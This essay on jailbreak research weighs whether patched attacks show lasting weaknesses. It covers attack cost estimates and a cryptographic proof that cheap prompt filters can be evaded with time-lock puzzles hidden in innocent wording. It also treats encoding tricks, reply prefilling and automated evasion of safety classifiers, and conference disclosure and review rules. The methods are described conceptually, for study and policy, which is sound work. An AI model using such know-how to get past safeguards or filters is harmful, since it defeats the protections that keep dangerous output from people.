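A later attack transferred to GPT-5 from a very different kind of model. In *Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM*, Lüdke and colleagues (2025) used a diffusion language model, which learns to fill gaps anywhere in a text, to generate requests that would plausibly precede a forbidden answer. According to ML Safety Newsletter's *Diffusion LLMs for Adversarial Attack Generation*, inputs from a small open-weight diffusion model succeeded on 53% of the harmful goals with GPT-5, compared with 13% for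 the next best automated method.

The attacker needed no access to GPT-5 while making these inputs, so the inputs couldn't have depended on a quirk that a search had found in it. They also read like ordinary text, and *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), a survey of such methods, notes that they would probably get past the perplexity filters that stop nonsense suffixes. However, the survey also says that the method's reported success rates vary widely. The result concerns a model released in August 2025, so it supports the claim that the weakness was shared at that time but doesn't show how OpenAI's current models would do.

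Independent discovery is also evidence of a lasting weakness, because an attack found by different methods probably isn't a fluke of one search. *From safety research prompt to cross model universal* describes a jailbreak that started as a prompt in a tool being built for safety research. Getting it to work reliably on one model took two or three hours, and confirming that it worked unchanged on three of four leading models took about three days. Pliny, a well-known jailbreaker, separately found a similar technique that worked on GPT-5.2. OpenAI researchers say that GPT-Red, the company's automated attacker, found the attack that imitates a model's reasoning at about the same time as Cui's team. Cui and Ye have since seen similar results on models from Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek.

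### What the next variant costs

FAR.AI's testers estimated the cost of finding new attacks. For the *AI Security Leaderboard*, they collected 67 building blocks for attacks, mostly from papers, code repositories and online forums. Developers patch prompts that circulate widely, so the testers expected exact copies to do poorly and rewrote most of the blocks, keeping only the underlying idea. The blocks can be combined in more than 100 million ways. The team tried 1,000 random combinations on each model and another 500 that an experienced tester had chosen.

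| Model | Universal jailbreaks, 1,000 random | Universal jailbreaks, 500 expert | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

The costs are FAR.AI's estimates for someone with its toolkit, not estimates of what a jailbreak would sell for. The Grok and Gemini jailbreaks easily pass the cost test. Blocking one would have gained the developer almost nothing, since the next costs less than a pair of shoes or a cheap flight.

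A comparison of two Grok versions shows that a developer can make progress on one danger while the same technique still works for others. The expert's combinations included ten universal jailbreaks for biological weapons on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In the other four areas (chemical, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber), the number stayed about the same or rose. Testing only biological requests would therefore have made the attack look fixed.

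The zeros for Claude and GPT are impressive, but the team may have missed some working jailbreaks. By Wilson's formula, no successes in 1,000 random tries is compatible with a true rate of up to 0.38%. Across 100 million combinations, that could mean about 380,000 working ones, though this figure is rough because the team spread its sample evenly over the main types of attack. The judge also missed 23.6% of the real successes in a check against human labels. If it missed the same share everywhere, a jailbreak would have to work on about 98% of requests to reach the 75% that FAR.AI required.

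FAR.AI also left out attacks that search against the live target, which tend to work best on strong defences but cost more to run. That probably explains how someone found a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.6 Sol for cyberattacks, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote in August 2026, a few weeks after the tests.

### The cryptographic argument

This evidence comes from particular models, so a developer can always reply that the next model will be better. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) tried to prove a more general result about filters that check a user's prompt before it reaches the model.

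Developers want such a filter to be much cheaper to run than the model, and the proof turns this saving against them. It uses a time-lock puzzle, a way of sealing a message so that anyone can open it, but only after a set amount of computing. In the best-known version, opening the puzzle means calculating:

x^(2^t) mod N

Here N is the product of two large secret primes, and the calculation takes t squarings in a row. Each squaring needs the result of the one before, so extra computers don't speed it up. The puzzle's maker knows the primes and can use a shortcut to seal it quickly, but anyone without them has to do every squaring to open it.

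In the proof, the attacker seals a forbidden request in a puzzle that the model has time to open and the filter does not, and hides the puzzle in the choice of words in an innocent prompt. There are many ways to word an ordinary prompt, so the result looks like any other. For every filter F that runs much faster than the model:

Pr[F accepts a disguised prompt] ≈ Pr[F accepts an ordinary prompt]

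If a filter can't tell disguised prompts from ordinary ones and lets through 99% of ordinary prompts, it must also let through about 99% of the disguised ones. To block the attack, it would have to block ordinary prompts at about the same rate.

The result has four main assumptions:

- Time-lock puzzles exist. Cryptographers widely believe this but have not proved it.
- The filter has much less computing time than the model.
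- Ordinary prompts vary enough to hide a puzzle in.
- The filter cannot look inside the model while it is working.

The theorem's most important limit is that it proves only the existence of a model that no fast filter can protect. Ball and colleagues construct such a model, which solves puzzles and obeys the instructions it finds inside, but they admit that its behaviour may be contrived. The theorem doesn't prove that Claude or ChatGPT would behave the same way. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* goes further, reporting that any safety system with fewer resources than its model will always have vulnerabilities. Ball and colleagues defend the general lesson by noting that weaknesses that looked artificial in theory have later led to real thefts, such as the loss of more than $60 million from Ethereum contracts in 2016.

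They also prove a result about filters that read the model's answer, including filters with more computing time than the model, but it applies only where harm is hard to recognise. Their example is a long business plan that saves money by subtly recommending that a company exclude certain clients. They accept that a filter is easy to build when harmful answers are easy to spot. An undisguised weapon recipe is usually much easier to recognise than a biased business plan, so the theorem is a weaker objection to the output classifiers that developers use against such recipes.

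A few months later, Jaiden Fairoze and other researchers got forbidden requests past the filters on Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok with a method simpler than the theory. They disguised the requests in a way that the models could decode but the filters could not. "We didn't really use any actual cryptography," Fairoze told Quanta Magazine. Wei and colleagues had predicted this in 2023, when they argued that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect. A developer can respond with a filter that can decode the disguise, or one that monitors the model's internal activity, but either costs more to run. On this reading, the argument gives developers good reason to expect cheap filters to fail, but little reason to give up on filters altogether.

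### Evidence that defences are improving

The UK's AI Security Institute has tested the leading companies' safeguards for more than two years, and its figures are the best evidence that fixes make models harder to jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two models released six months apart. For certain kinds of request, the later model took experts about 40 times as much effort to jailbreak. Xander Davies, who leads the institute's red team, said in a December 2025 talk, *State of Jailbreaks*, that the earlier model took ten minutes and the later one seven hours.

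More recently, the team broke through the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot and got hacking advice from it in about six hours, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The Star, May 2026). The six-hour and seven-hour results are both much longer than ten minutes, but they come from different tests, so they don't show that progress has stalled.

A patch is more useful when finding the next variant takes hours of expert work. If a jailbreak takes seven hours to find rather than ten minutes, the attacker loses a working day each time the developer blocks one. Most casual attackers would presumably give up, but a government or a criminal group would not. Once an expert has found a universal jailbreak, other people can also copy it until the developer blocks it.

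The institute's own results also show why the improvement might not last. In February 2026, the AI Security Institute wrote that it had jailbroken every model it had tested. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, by Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, describes an automated attack that evades the strongest classifiers in use without any inside information about them. Such classifiers had survived thousands of hours of human attacks. The hours people need to break a defence are therefore no longer a good measure of its strength once someone automates the work.

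Layering defences also makes attacks harder, because an attack has to get past every layer. If an attack has a 10% chance of getting past each of three independent layers, it will get past all three on average once in a thousand tries. Real layers are less independent, because a disguise that gets past the input filter may also get past the output filter, but even partly independent layers help a great deal.

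Layers can also reduce what a successful attacker gets. When Claude Fable 5's classifiers detect a cyber request, Anthropic passes it to the weaker Opus 4.8. According to HEAL Security, the company said outside testers had spent more than 1,000 hours on Fable 5 before its release and found no universal jailbreak. Within days of the launch, Pliny announced a successful attack, but SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that the company denied it was a real jailbreak. Neither the number of testing hours nor Pliny's announcement is strong evidence without the full record of the tests.

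Florian Tramèr, a computer scientist at ETH Zürich who admires the work of Cui's team, agrees that leading models are much harder to attack than they were, though perhaps not hard enough for highly sensitive uses. FAR.AI is more optimistic about the flaws it found. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes each one as belonging to a known class of attack that other companies' products already defend against. If so, a class of attack can work on several models yet last only until their developers adopt the known defence.

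Some apparent classes of weakness may also be one company's mistake. Two early attacks on OpenAI's models used a setting that let customers change the probability of particular words and so learn more about the model's choices than OpenAI intended. OpenAI changed how the setting behaved, and both attacks stopped working. A paper that had presented them as a weakness of language models in general would have been wrong, at least about the route of attack.

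But an attack's success can also depend partly on access that the developer chose to provide. Andriushchenko and colleagues later ran their own search on OpenAI's models using the limited probabilities that the company had since decided to publish. Similarly, Anthropic was unusual in letting customers write the start of Claude's reply, and the team used this feature to reach a 100% success rate on every Claude model it tested. Anthropic chose to offer the feature, but many models tend to carry on from a compliant opening.

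### The four tests on five attacks

| Attack | Variants after a fix | Other developers' models | Mechanism | Cost of a new variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 suffixes | Yes, within days | Some, with many failures | Good support for the compliant opening | Low on GPT-3.5, higher on GPT-4 |
| Inception | Unclear, since no company described its fix | Yes, eight services | Plausible but untested | Unknown |
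| Imitated reasoning | No documented fix to test against | Yes, by the team's account | Tested inside several models | Not measured |
| Writing the start of the reply | None where the company removed the feature | Yes, wherever the feature exists | Same as for the suffixes | Almost nothing, or impossible |
| FAR.AI's combinations | Yes, rewritten from public prompts | Grok and Gemini, but not Claude or GPT | Several at once | $58 to more than $14,000 |

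The suffixes are the strongest evidence for a class of attacks, although mainly on 2023 models. The evidence from Inception is much weaker, because it worked very widely but nobody has shown why or measured how easily an attacker could replace it. Someone writing about Inception could fairly claim that many companies shared a flaw in early 2025, but would need new experiments to claim that the flaw lasts.

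### What would show either side to be wrong

"Every model can be jailbroken" is hard to refute, because someone can always say that a failed attacker should have tried longer. The claim becomes testable once it specifies how much time and money the attacker has. If the weakness isn't lasting, skilled teams within those limits should start to fail on new models, even with methods the developer has never seen. The AI Security Institute would begin to report systems it could not break. Training a model to refuse requests in one disguise would also protect it against other disguises, and new abilities would stop creating new weaknesses.

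People who think the fixes are real should expect the effort needed to break a model to keep rising, for both automated attacks and human experts. They would be wrong if new methods regularly cut the time back to minutes, if attackers could replace each blocked jailbreak for about what the last one cost, or if the gains came mostly from refusing harmless requests. The hours and dollar figures above don't rule out the last possibility, because they measure how hard a model is to break, not how useful it remains.

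Each side currently has trouble explaining some of the results. The institute has broken everything it has tested, which would be unexpected if developers were removing the underlying weaknesses. But a 40-fold rise in effort within six months is hard to explain if patches only block particular strings. The institute could narrow the disagreement by giving its experts the same requests and budget on each new model and publishing every result, including the failures. It would also need to run its best automated attack each time, because a defence that slows human experts may not slow a program.

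## How reviewers judge an attack that no longer works

A paper can still be published if the attack it reports is fixed before review ends. Two papers accepted at ICLR in 2025 reported attacks on models that had changed since the papers' first versions, and their authors handled the change differently.

### Two papers whose targets changed

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) published the repeated-word attack on ChatGPT in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* after a 90-day embargo. By the time ICLR's reviewers wrote their reports in the autumn of 2024, OpenAI had known about the attack for 14 months. At about the same time, Unit 42 could get only one of 17 AI applications to leak data this way, but ICLR still accepted the work.

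In 2023 the team measured how much memorised text an attacker could extract from open, partly open and closed models, using a new attack to extract it from ChatGPT. In the accepted version, *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models*, Nasr, Rando and colleagues (2025) present two attacks and focus on whether training a model to follow instructions harmlessly also stops it from revealing what it memorised. That question still matters after OpenAI blocks one odd request. The team may have changed the emphasis because of a fix, because of reviewers' comments, or just because they had found a second attack.

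*Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* added newer targets instead. Its abstract for a 2024 workshop at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) reports a success rate of "nearly 100%". A later version reports 100% and includes GPT-4o, which OpenAI released after the first preprint. The researchers rewrote their template for GPT-4o, so they were in effect testing an adapted attack. Adding a newer model is a good answer to a reviewer who suspects that the attack worked only on old ones, although the new target soon goes out of date as well.

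Neither acceptance shows whether the reviewers considered later changes to the models, or how much those changes mattered to them. Two accepted papers are also poor evidence of normal practice, because a paper rejected over a patch would not be among them.

ICLR is a better place to study how often a patch hurts a paper than NeurIPS, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, because ICLR keeps rejected submissions online with their reviews. NeurIPS (2026) says in its *Main Track Handbook* that it will publish the reviews of accepted papers, but it gives rejected authors two weeks to decide whether to make theirs public. A count based on NeurIPS would therefore probably miss many papers that were rejected because of a patch. NeurIPS ethics reviews, where questions about disclosure are likely to come up, are even harder to study. In a May call for ethics reviewers, NeurIPS (2026)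 let authors whose papers are accepted decide whether to publish them.

### Rando's case against most jailbreak papers

Some researchers would like conferences to reject most new jailbreak papers, whether or not the attack still works. In *Do not write that jailbreak paper*, a 2025 ICLR blog post, Rando compares the field to ImageNet, an image-recognition contest in which teams competed for slightly higher scores. Rando asks authors to decide before they start whether they are looking for a new vulnerability or a better way to exploit a known one, and doesn't find the second very interesting academically.

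By these criteria, a paper at a main conference should break a model or defence that someone claims is robust. The developer must have trained the model to refuse, and the test requests must violate the policy behind that training, or the finding probably won't carry over to other systems. Rando has in mind attacks that systematically get past defences like Circuit Breakers, which disrupts a model's internal processing when it starts to produce harmful text. Attacks on new kinds of system also count, such as agents or models that take images as well as text. Another fictional scenario or encoding does not count, because researchers already know that role-play and encodings can work.

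Rando sees little value in showing that a small change to an attack gets past a developer's patch, since "we know that patches do not fix the underlying vulnerabilities". Rando also notes that researchers still test models with the original 2023 suffix attack rather than its slightly improved successors, which suggests that the improvements mattered little.

A small change to an attack can defeat many patches, but not all, such as the removal of an interface feature. Nobody knows whether a small change will defeat a particular patch until someone tries, and a well-run attempt that failed would be at least as interesting as one that succeeded. NeurIPS has a contribution type for negative results, which would suit a careful study of a fix that held.

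A small change can also be useful as part of a larger measurement. Shen and colleagues' rewording of old prompts would have failed Rando's test as a separate paper, but in their study of three snapshots it helped show how narrow OpenAI's safeguard was.

It's also hard to say when a change is small. In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, an earlier statement of their argument about progress, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) concede that there is no universal standard for which inputs count as valid or novel attacks. The attack that imitates a model's reasoning could pass for another kind of role-play, and a reviewer who looked only at the wording could easily have missed the tested explanation that made it new.

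### The replies Rando records

Colleagues told Rando that researchers are bad at judging the impact of their own work because they tend to believe the paper they want to write is worth writing. Rando agrees and suggests asking outside colleagues while the project is still an idea. This leaves more of the judgement to reviewers, who need clear criteria of their own.

Others defended incremental work because it brings people into the field and builds knowledge that may eventually lead to a breakthrough. Rando largely agrees but would prefer newcomers to work, where possible, on problems where their effort makes more difference. This defense seems a good reason for a student to build a variant of a known attack, but a weaker reason for a main conference to publish it, since a workshop or a repository like JailbreakBench could take it.

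The third reply is that systems may actually be improving. Rando attributes most of the improvement to closed systems with many hidden components. If systems are improving, the case for publishing retests is stronger, because measuring the improvement requires running attacks again.

Rando and colleagues want reviewers to judge each paper by its stated purpose, which is a more flexible standard than the one in the blog post. They think a demonstration on a real system can be valuable even if nobody can define harm precisely, as long as the possible damage is clear and immediate. For papers meant to advance scientific understanding, they favour narrow problems with formal definitions, so that later teams can measure progress.

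Under this standard, a conference still needs a reason to publish a warning that the company has already acted on. Good reasons would be that other companies have the same flaw, or that readers can learn from how the first company fixed it.

### What machine-learning conferences require

The ethics codes of ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML cover disclosure only in general terms, and none sets an embargo.

NeurIPS gives the most specific instruction, which is that authors who expose a security vulnerability should follow the system owner's responsible disclosure procedures. This works reasonably well for ordinary software, but for jailbreaks it makes authors depend on the companies' terms, which may forbid publication or provide no disclosure procedure.

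In its code, last reviewed in August 2020, ICLR asks researchers to disclose a system's problems to "the appropriate parties", including anyone who may deploy it. This is broader than the NeurIPS instruction because it covers businesses that build products on another company's model. The owner of the one application that still leaked data in Unit 42's test may have been such a business. But ICLR sets no deadline and describes the code as a set of principles, not prescriptions.

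ICLR 2027 recommends an ethics statement of up to one page for papers that raise concerns, such as "potentially harmful insights". It also strongly encourages a paragraph on reproducibility. Both are optional, but a statement on the use of AI is required.

ICML's *Research Ethics* adapts the NeurIPS code and adds no rule about notifying developers. Authors must make a reasonable effort to identify and discuss risks that come directly from their methods. Reviewers can flag a paper for legal compliance, among other concerns, and ICML lists terms of use as an example. Because testing for harmful output usually breaks a company's terms, a reviewer could flag almost any jailbreak paper on this ground.

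When a paper is flagged for ethics review at NeurIPS, ethics reviewers comment and the authors can respond. Only the program chairs can reject a paper on ethical grounds, and they do so only in extreme cases.

### What security conferences require

The 2026 call for papers for USENIX Security, one of the main computer-security conferences, required all authors to attest that they had considered the ethics of their research and of their plans after publication, according to IEEE's notice *USENIX Security 2026*. They also had to add an ethics appendix of up to one page. The chairs could reject a paper without review if its statements were missing or inadequate.

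*A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (2025) notes that the 2026 call also required an analysis based on stakeholders, the people and organisations that the research may affect. For a jailbreak, these would include the developer, other companies whose models share the flaw, their customers, and anyone an attacker could harm. USENIX Security says in its 2027 call that authors should address ethical questions before they do the research, so a team that first considers disclosure while writing the paper has started too late.

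These requirements leave some room for judgement. In its 2025 guidelines, USENIX Security required authors to think carefully about ethics but did not require them to follow the guidelines exactly.

USENIX Security is stricter about evidence. Under its *Ethics and open science policy*, papers can be rejected immediately, even after acceptance, if authors don't share their code and data publicly and permanently. Applied literally, this would exclude anyone who withholds working jailbreaks, but IEEE describes an exception. Authors who can't share material must explain why in an open-science appendix. A careful explanation of what they withheld and who can inspect it would seem to qualify.

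USENIX Security requires machine learning work to be relevant to the broader systems security community, so it might reject a jailbreak paper about one chatbot's refusals as out of scope before anyone considers whether the attack still works.

The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy has influenced the rules of other conferences. *Ethics and Etiquette*, for Financial Cryptography and Data Security 2027, contains guidelines that the organisers took or adapted from the symposium's. One section covers disclosing vulnerabilities, including software flaws and weaknesses in hardware design. Authors must provide clear evidence that they met ethical standards, and the chairs may ask them for more information or reject the paper.

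The symposium's publication schedule also limits how long an embargo can last. For 2027, the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy requires the final version within a month of acceptance and publishes it immediately, without waiting for the event in May. Authors therefore need the embargo to end by then. If it can't, they may be able to submit later. According to IEEE, the 2026 symposium took papers in June and again in November 2025, so authors who missed the first deadline had to wait about five months rather than a year.

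### When the fix arrives during review

The rules for responding to reviews may affect how reviewers judge a patched attack more than the ethics rules do. ICLR 2027 released its reviews on 29 October, 43 days after the submission deadline, and let authors revise their papers until 11 November. If a developer blocked an attack in early November, the authors could rerun it and correct the paper before the decision. Reviewers could still ignore changes that differed too much from the original paper.

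NeurIPS did not allow revisions during review in 2026. Authors could report new results in a reply of up to 10,000 characters to each review, without attaching files. Reviewers were supposed to use these replies only for clarification and to base their recommendations on the original submission. If a developer patched the attack during review, authors could add that to the paper only in the final version, after acceptance.

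ICLR's system is better for keeping a paper accurate but worse for keeping it secret. The reviews are public from the day of release, and anyone with an account can comment. In the sample embargo calendar, the researchers tell the developer 45 days before the deadline. With ICLR's 2027 dates, the reviews would appear on day 88, two days before the embargo ends. Telling the developer slightly earlier would solve this. Withdrawing the paper would not help, because ICLR keeps withdrawn submissions online and adds the authors' names.

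### Three questions for a reviewer

A reviewer can avoid much of the confusion about patches by asking separately whether the result was true when the authors measured it, whether anyone can check it now, and whether readers can learn anything from it beyond the input that the developer blocked.

To judge whether a finding was true when measured, the reviewer should look for the test dates, the exact version, the complete replies and the judge's error rate. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) dates its results well. It states that the experiments ran from mid-August to mid-September 2025, that the affected companies were notified shortly afterwards, and that publication followed a 90-day wait. It also reports that the attack did badly on GPT-4.1, which needed many more attempts (about 20 times as many in one comparison) and eventually refused to continue. Its conclusion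 that extraction "remains a risk" is a little less careful, because the tests were nearly four months old when the paper came out on 6 January.

The judge needs checking as well. Nguyen and colleagues recommend that the final judge be a different model from the one that guided the attack, where possible. They disclose that in their study one Qwen3 model did both jobs for two of the attacks. They point out that two judges can produce the same success rate and still disagree about individual replies. If each marks 45 of 50 replies as successes but the five failures are different, they disagree on ten replies. Nguyen and colleagues would also rerun a judge on the same replies with harmless changes, such as new formatting, to see whether its verdicts change.

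A fix is some evidence that the attack was real, since a company has little reason to block something that never worked. But reviewers shouldn't accept an unsupported claim about a fix from either the developer or the researchers. Maple and colleagues say verification should rest on saved evidence and independent review, not on a developer's word alone. Researchers can also mistakenly conclude that an attack was patched, since reused inputs sometimes fail on models that nobody has changed.

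If the developer has changed a hosted system, outsiders may be unable to repeat the original test. They can still rescore the saved replies and run the attack on an open-weight model. Tools such as Jailbreak Foundry reduce the work of rebuilding an attack for this purpose, although Fang and colleagues acknowledge that such tools also make misuse easier.

Reviewers should not test a confidential jailbreak by pasting it into a commercial chatbot. NeurIPS forbids them from sharing any information about a submission with unapproved language models, and the test could also reveal the attack to a company that the authors have not yet told. ICLR lets authors share code more safely by posting a link that only the reviewers and area chairs, who oversee the reviewing, can see. Code in the supplementary file becomes public along with the paper.

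When nobody can rerun the test, authors can often solve the problem by narrowing their claim. Saved replies can support the claim that "the attack succeeded on 45 of 50 requests to this snapshot on 2 March", but claiming that "this company's models are unsafe" would need current tests of several models.

**Can readers learn anything from the attack beyond the blocked input?** The reviewer can use the four tests for a vulnerability class: variants, other developers' models, mechanism and cost. A reviewer who thinks the attack is an old one reworded should name the old one. NeurIPS asks reviewers to give references when they question a paper's novelty, which protects authors from reviewers who only feel they have seen the attack before.

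### Two invented submissions

Suppose a reviewer receives two papers, each reporting a 90% success rate on a hosted model that its owner has since patched.

The first team took a well-known role-play prompt that a company had blocked and moved the story to a new setting. The new version worked on 45 of 50 requests to a dated snapshot of the model. The team saved every reply and had people label them all. Three weeks after the team reported the attack, the same inputs worked on one of the 50 requests. The team tested no other models and made no further variants.

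The second team found that refusals in three open-weight models depended on an internal signal, and that a certain kind of input weakened it. If this explanation was right, restoring the signal artificially should make the models refuse again. When the team did this, the attack's success rate fell from 84% to 9%. Adding a random signal of the same strength left it at 82%. The attack had also worked on 45 of 50 requests to a hosted model. However, the team had recorded only a model name that could point to different versions over time, and the company blocked the attack before the team noticed the mistake.

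| Question | Reworded role-play | New mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Was it true when measured? | Yes, on one dated snapshot | Yes on the open-weight models, but the hosted version is unknown |
| Can anyone check it now? | Only from the saved replies | Yes on the open-weight models |
| Does it teach anything more? | Very little | Yes, a tested cause that may affect other models |

Reviewers can't distinguish the two papers by their headline success rate. Both had 45 successes in 50, for which Wilson's formula gives an interval of 79 to 96%, and the interval doesn't show why the attacks worked.

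The first paper documents its hosted test better, but it belongs in a repository or a workshop. Its authors could make it much stronger by measuring how many rewordings it took to get past each of several successive patches. That would show whether the company's fixes were making the attack harder, which one successful rewording cannot show.

The second paper should be accepted to the main conference after a correction. The authors should remove the 90% figure from the abstract, say that they don't know which hosted version they tested, and base their main claim on the open-weight models. Even then, a result from three models doesn't show that every model depends on the same signal. Another team can test that, because the models are still available.

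The patches make little difference to either recommendation. If the role-play still worked, the first team would have a more urgent reason to warn the company, but reviewers would learn no more from the paper than they do now.

### Penalising authors for reporting early

Reviewers who lower a paper's score because its attack no longer works give authors a reason to delay telling the developer. Suppose two teams find equally good attacks just before ICLR's deadline of 16 September 2026. One tells the developer that day, and the attack is patched before the reviewers discuss it. The other waits for the decision, due on 9 December, so it can say its attack still works. The second team may look more convincing, but its delay leaves users exposed for another 12 weeks.

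If reviewers always disregarded patches, authors could report an attack that never worked and blame a patch for its failure. A reviewer should disregard the patch only if the authors have good evidence that the attack originally worked.

Conferences such as NeurIPS could tell reviewers not to count a fix against authors who reported the attack and kept a proper record. NeurIPS already protects authors from some events late in their work. For the 2026 conference, it generally would not reject a paper because of similar work that appeared online after 1 March. Authors who write that the developer has fixed the attack are also being open about a limitation, which NeurIPS already asks reviewers to reward.
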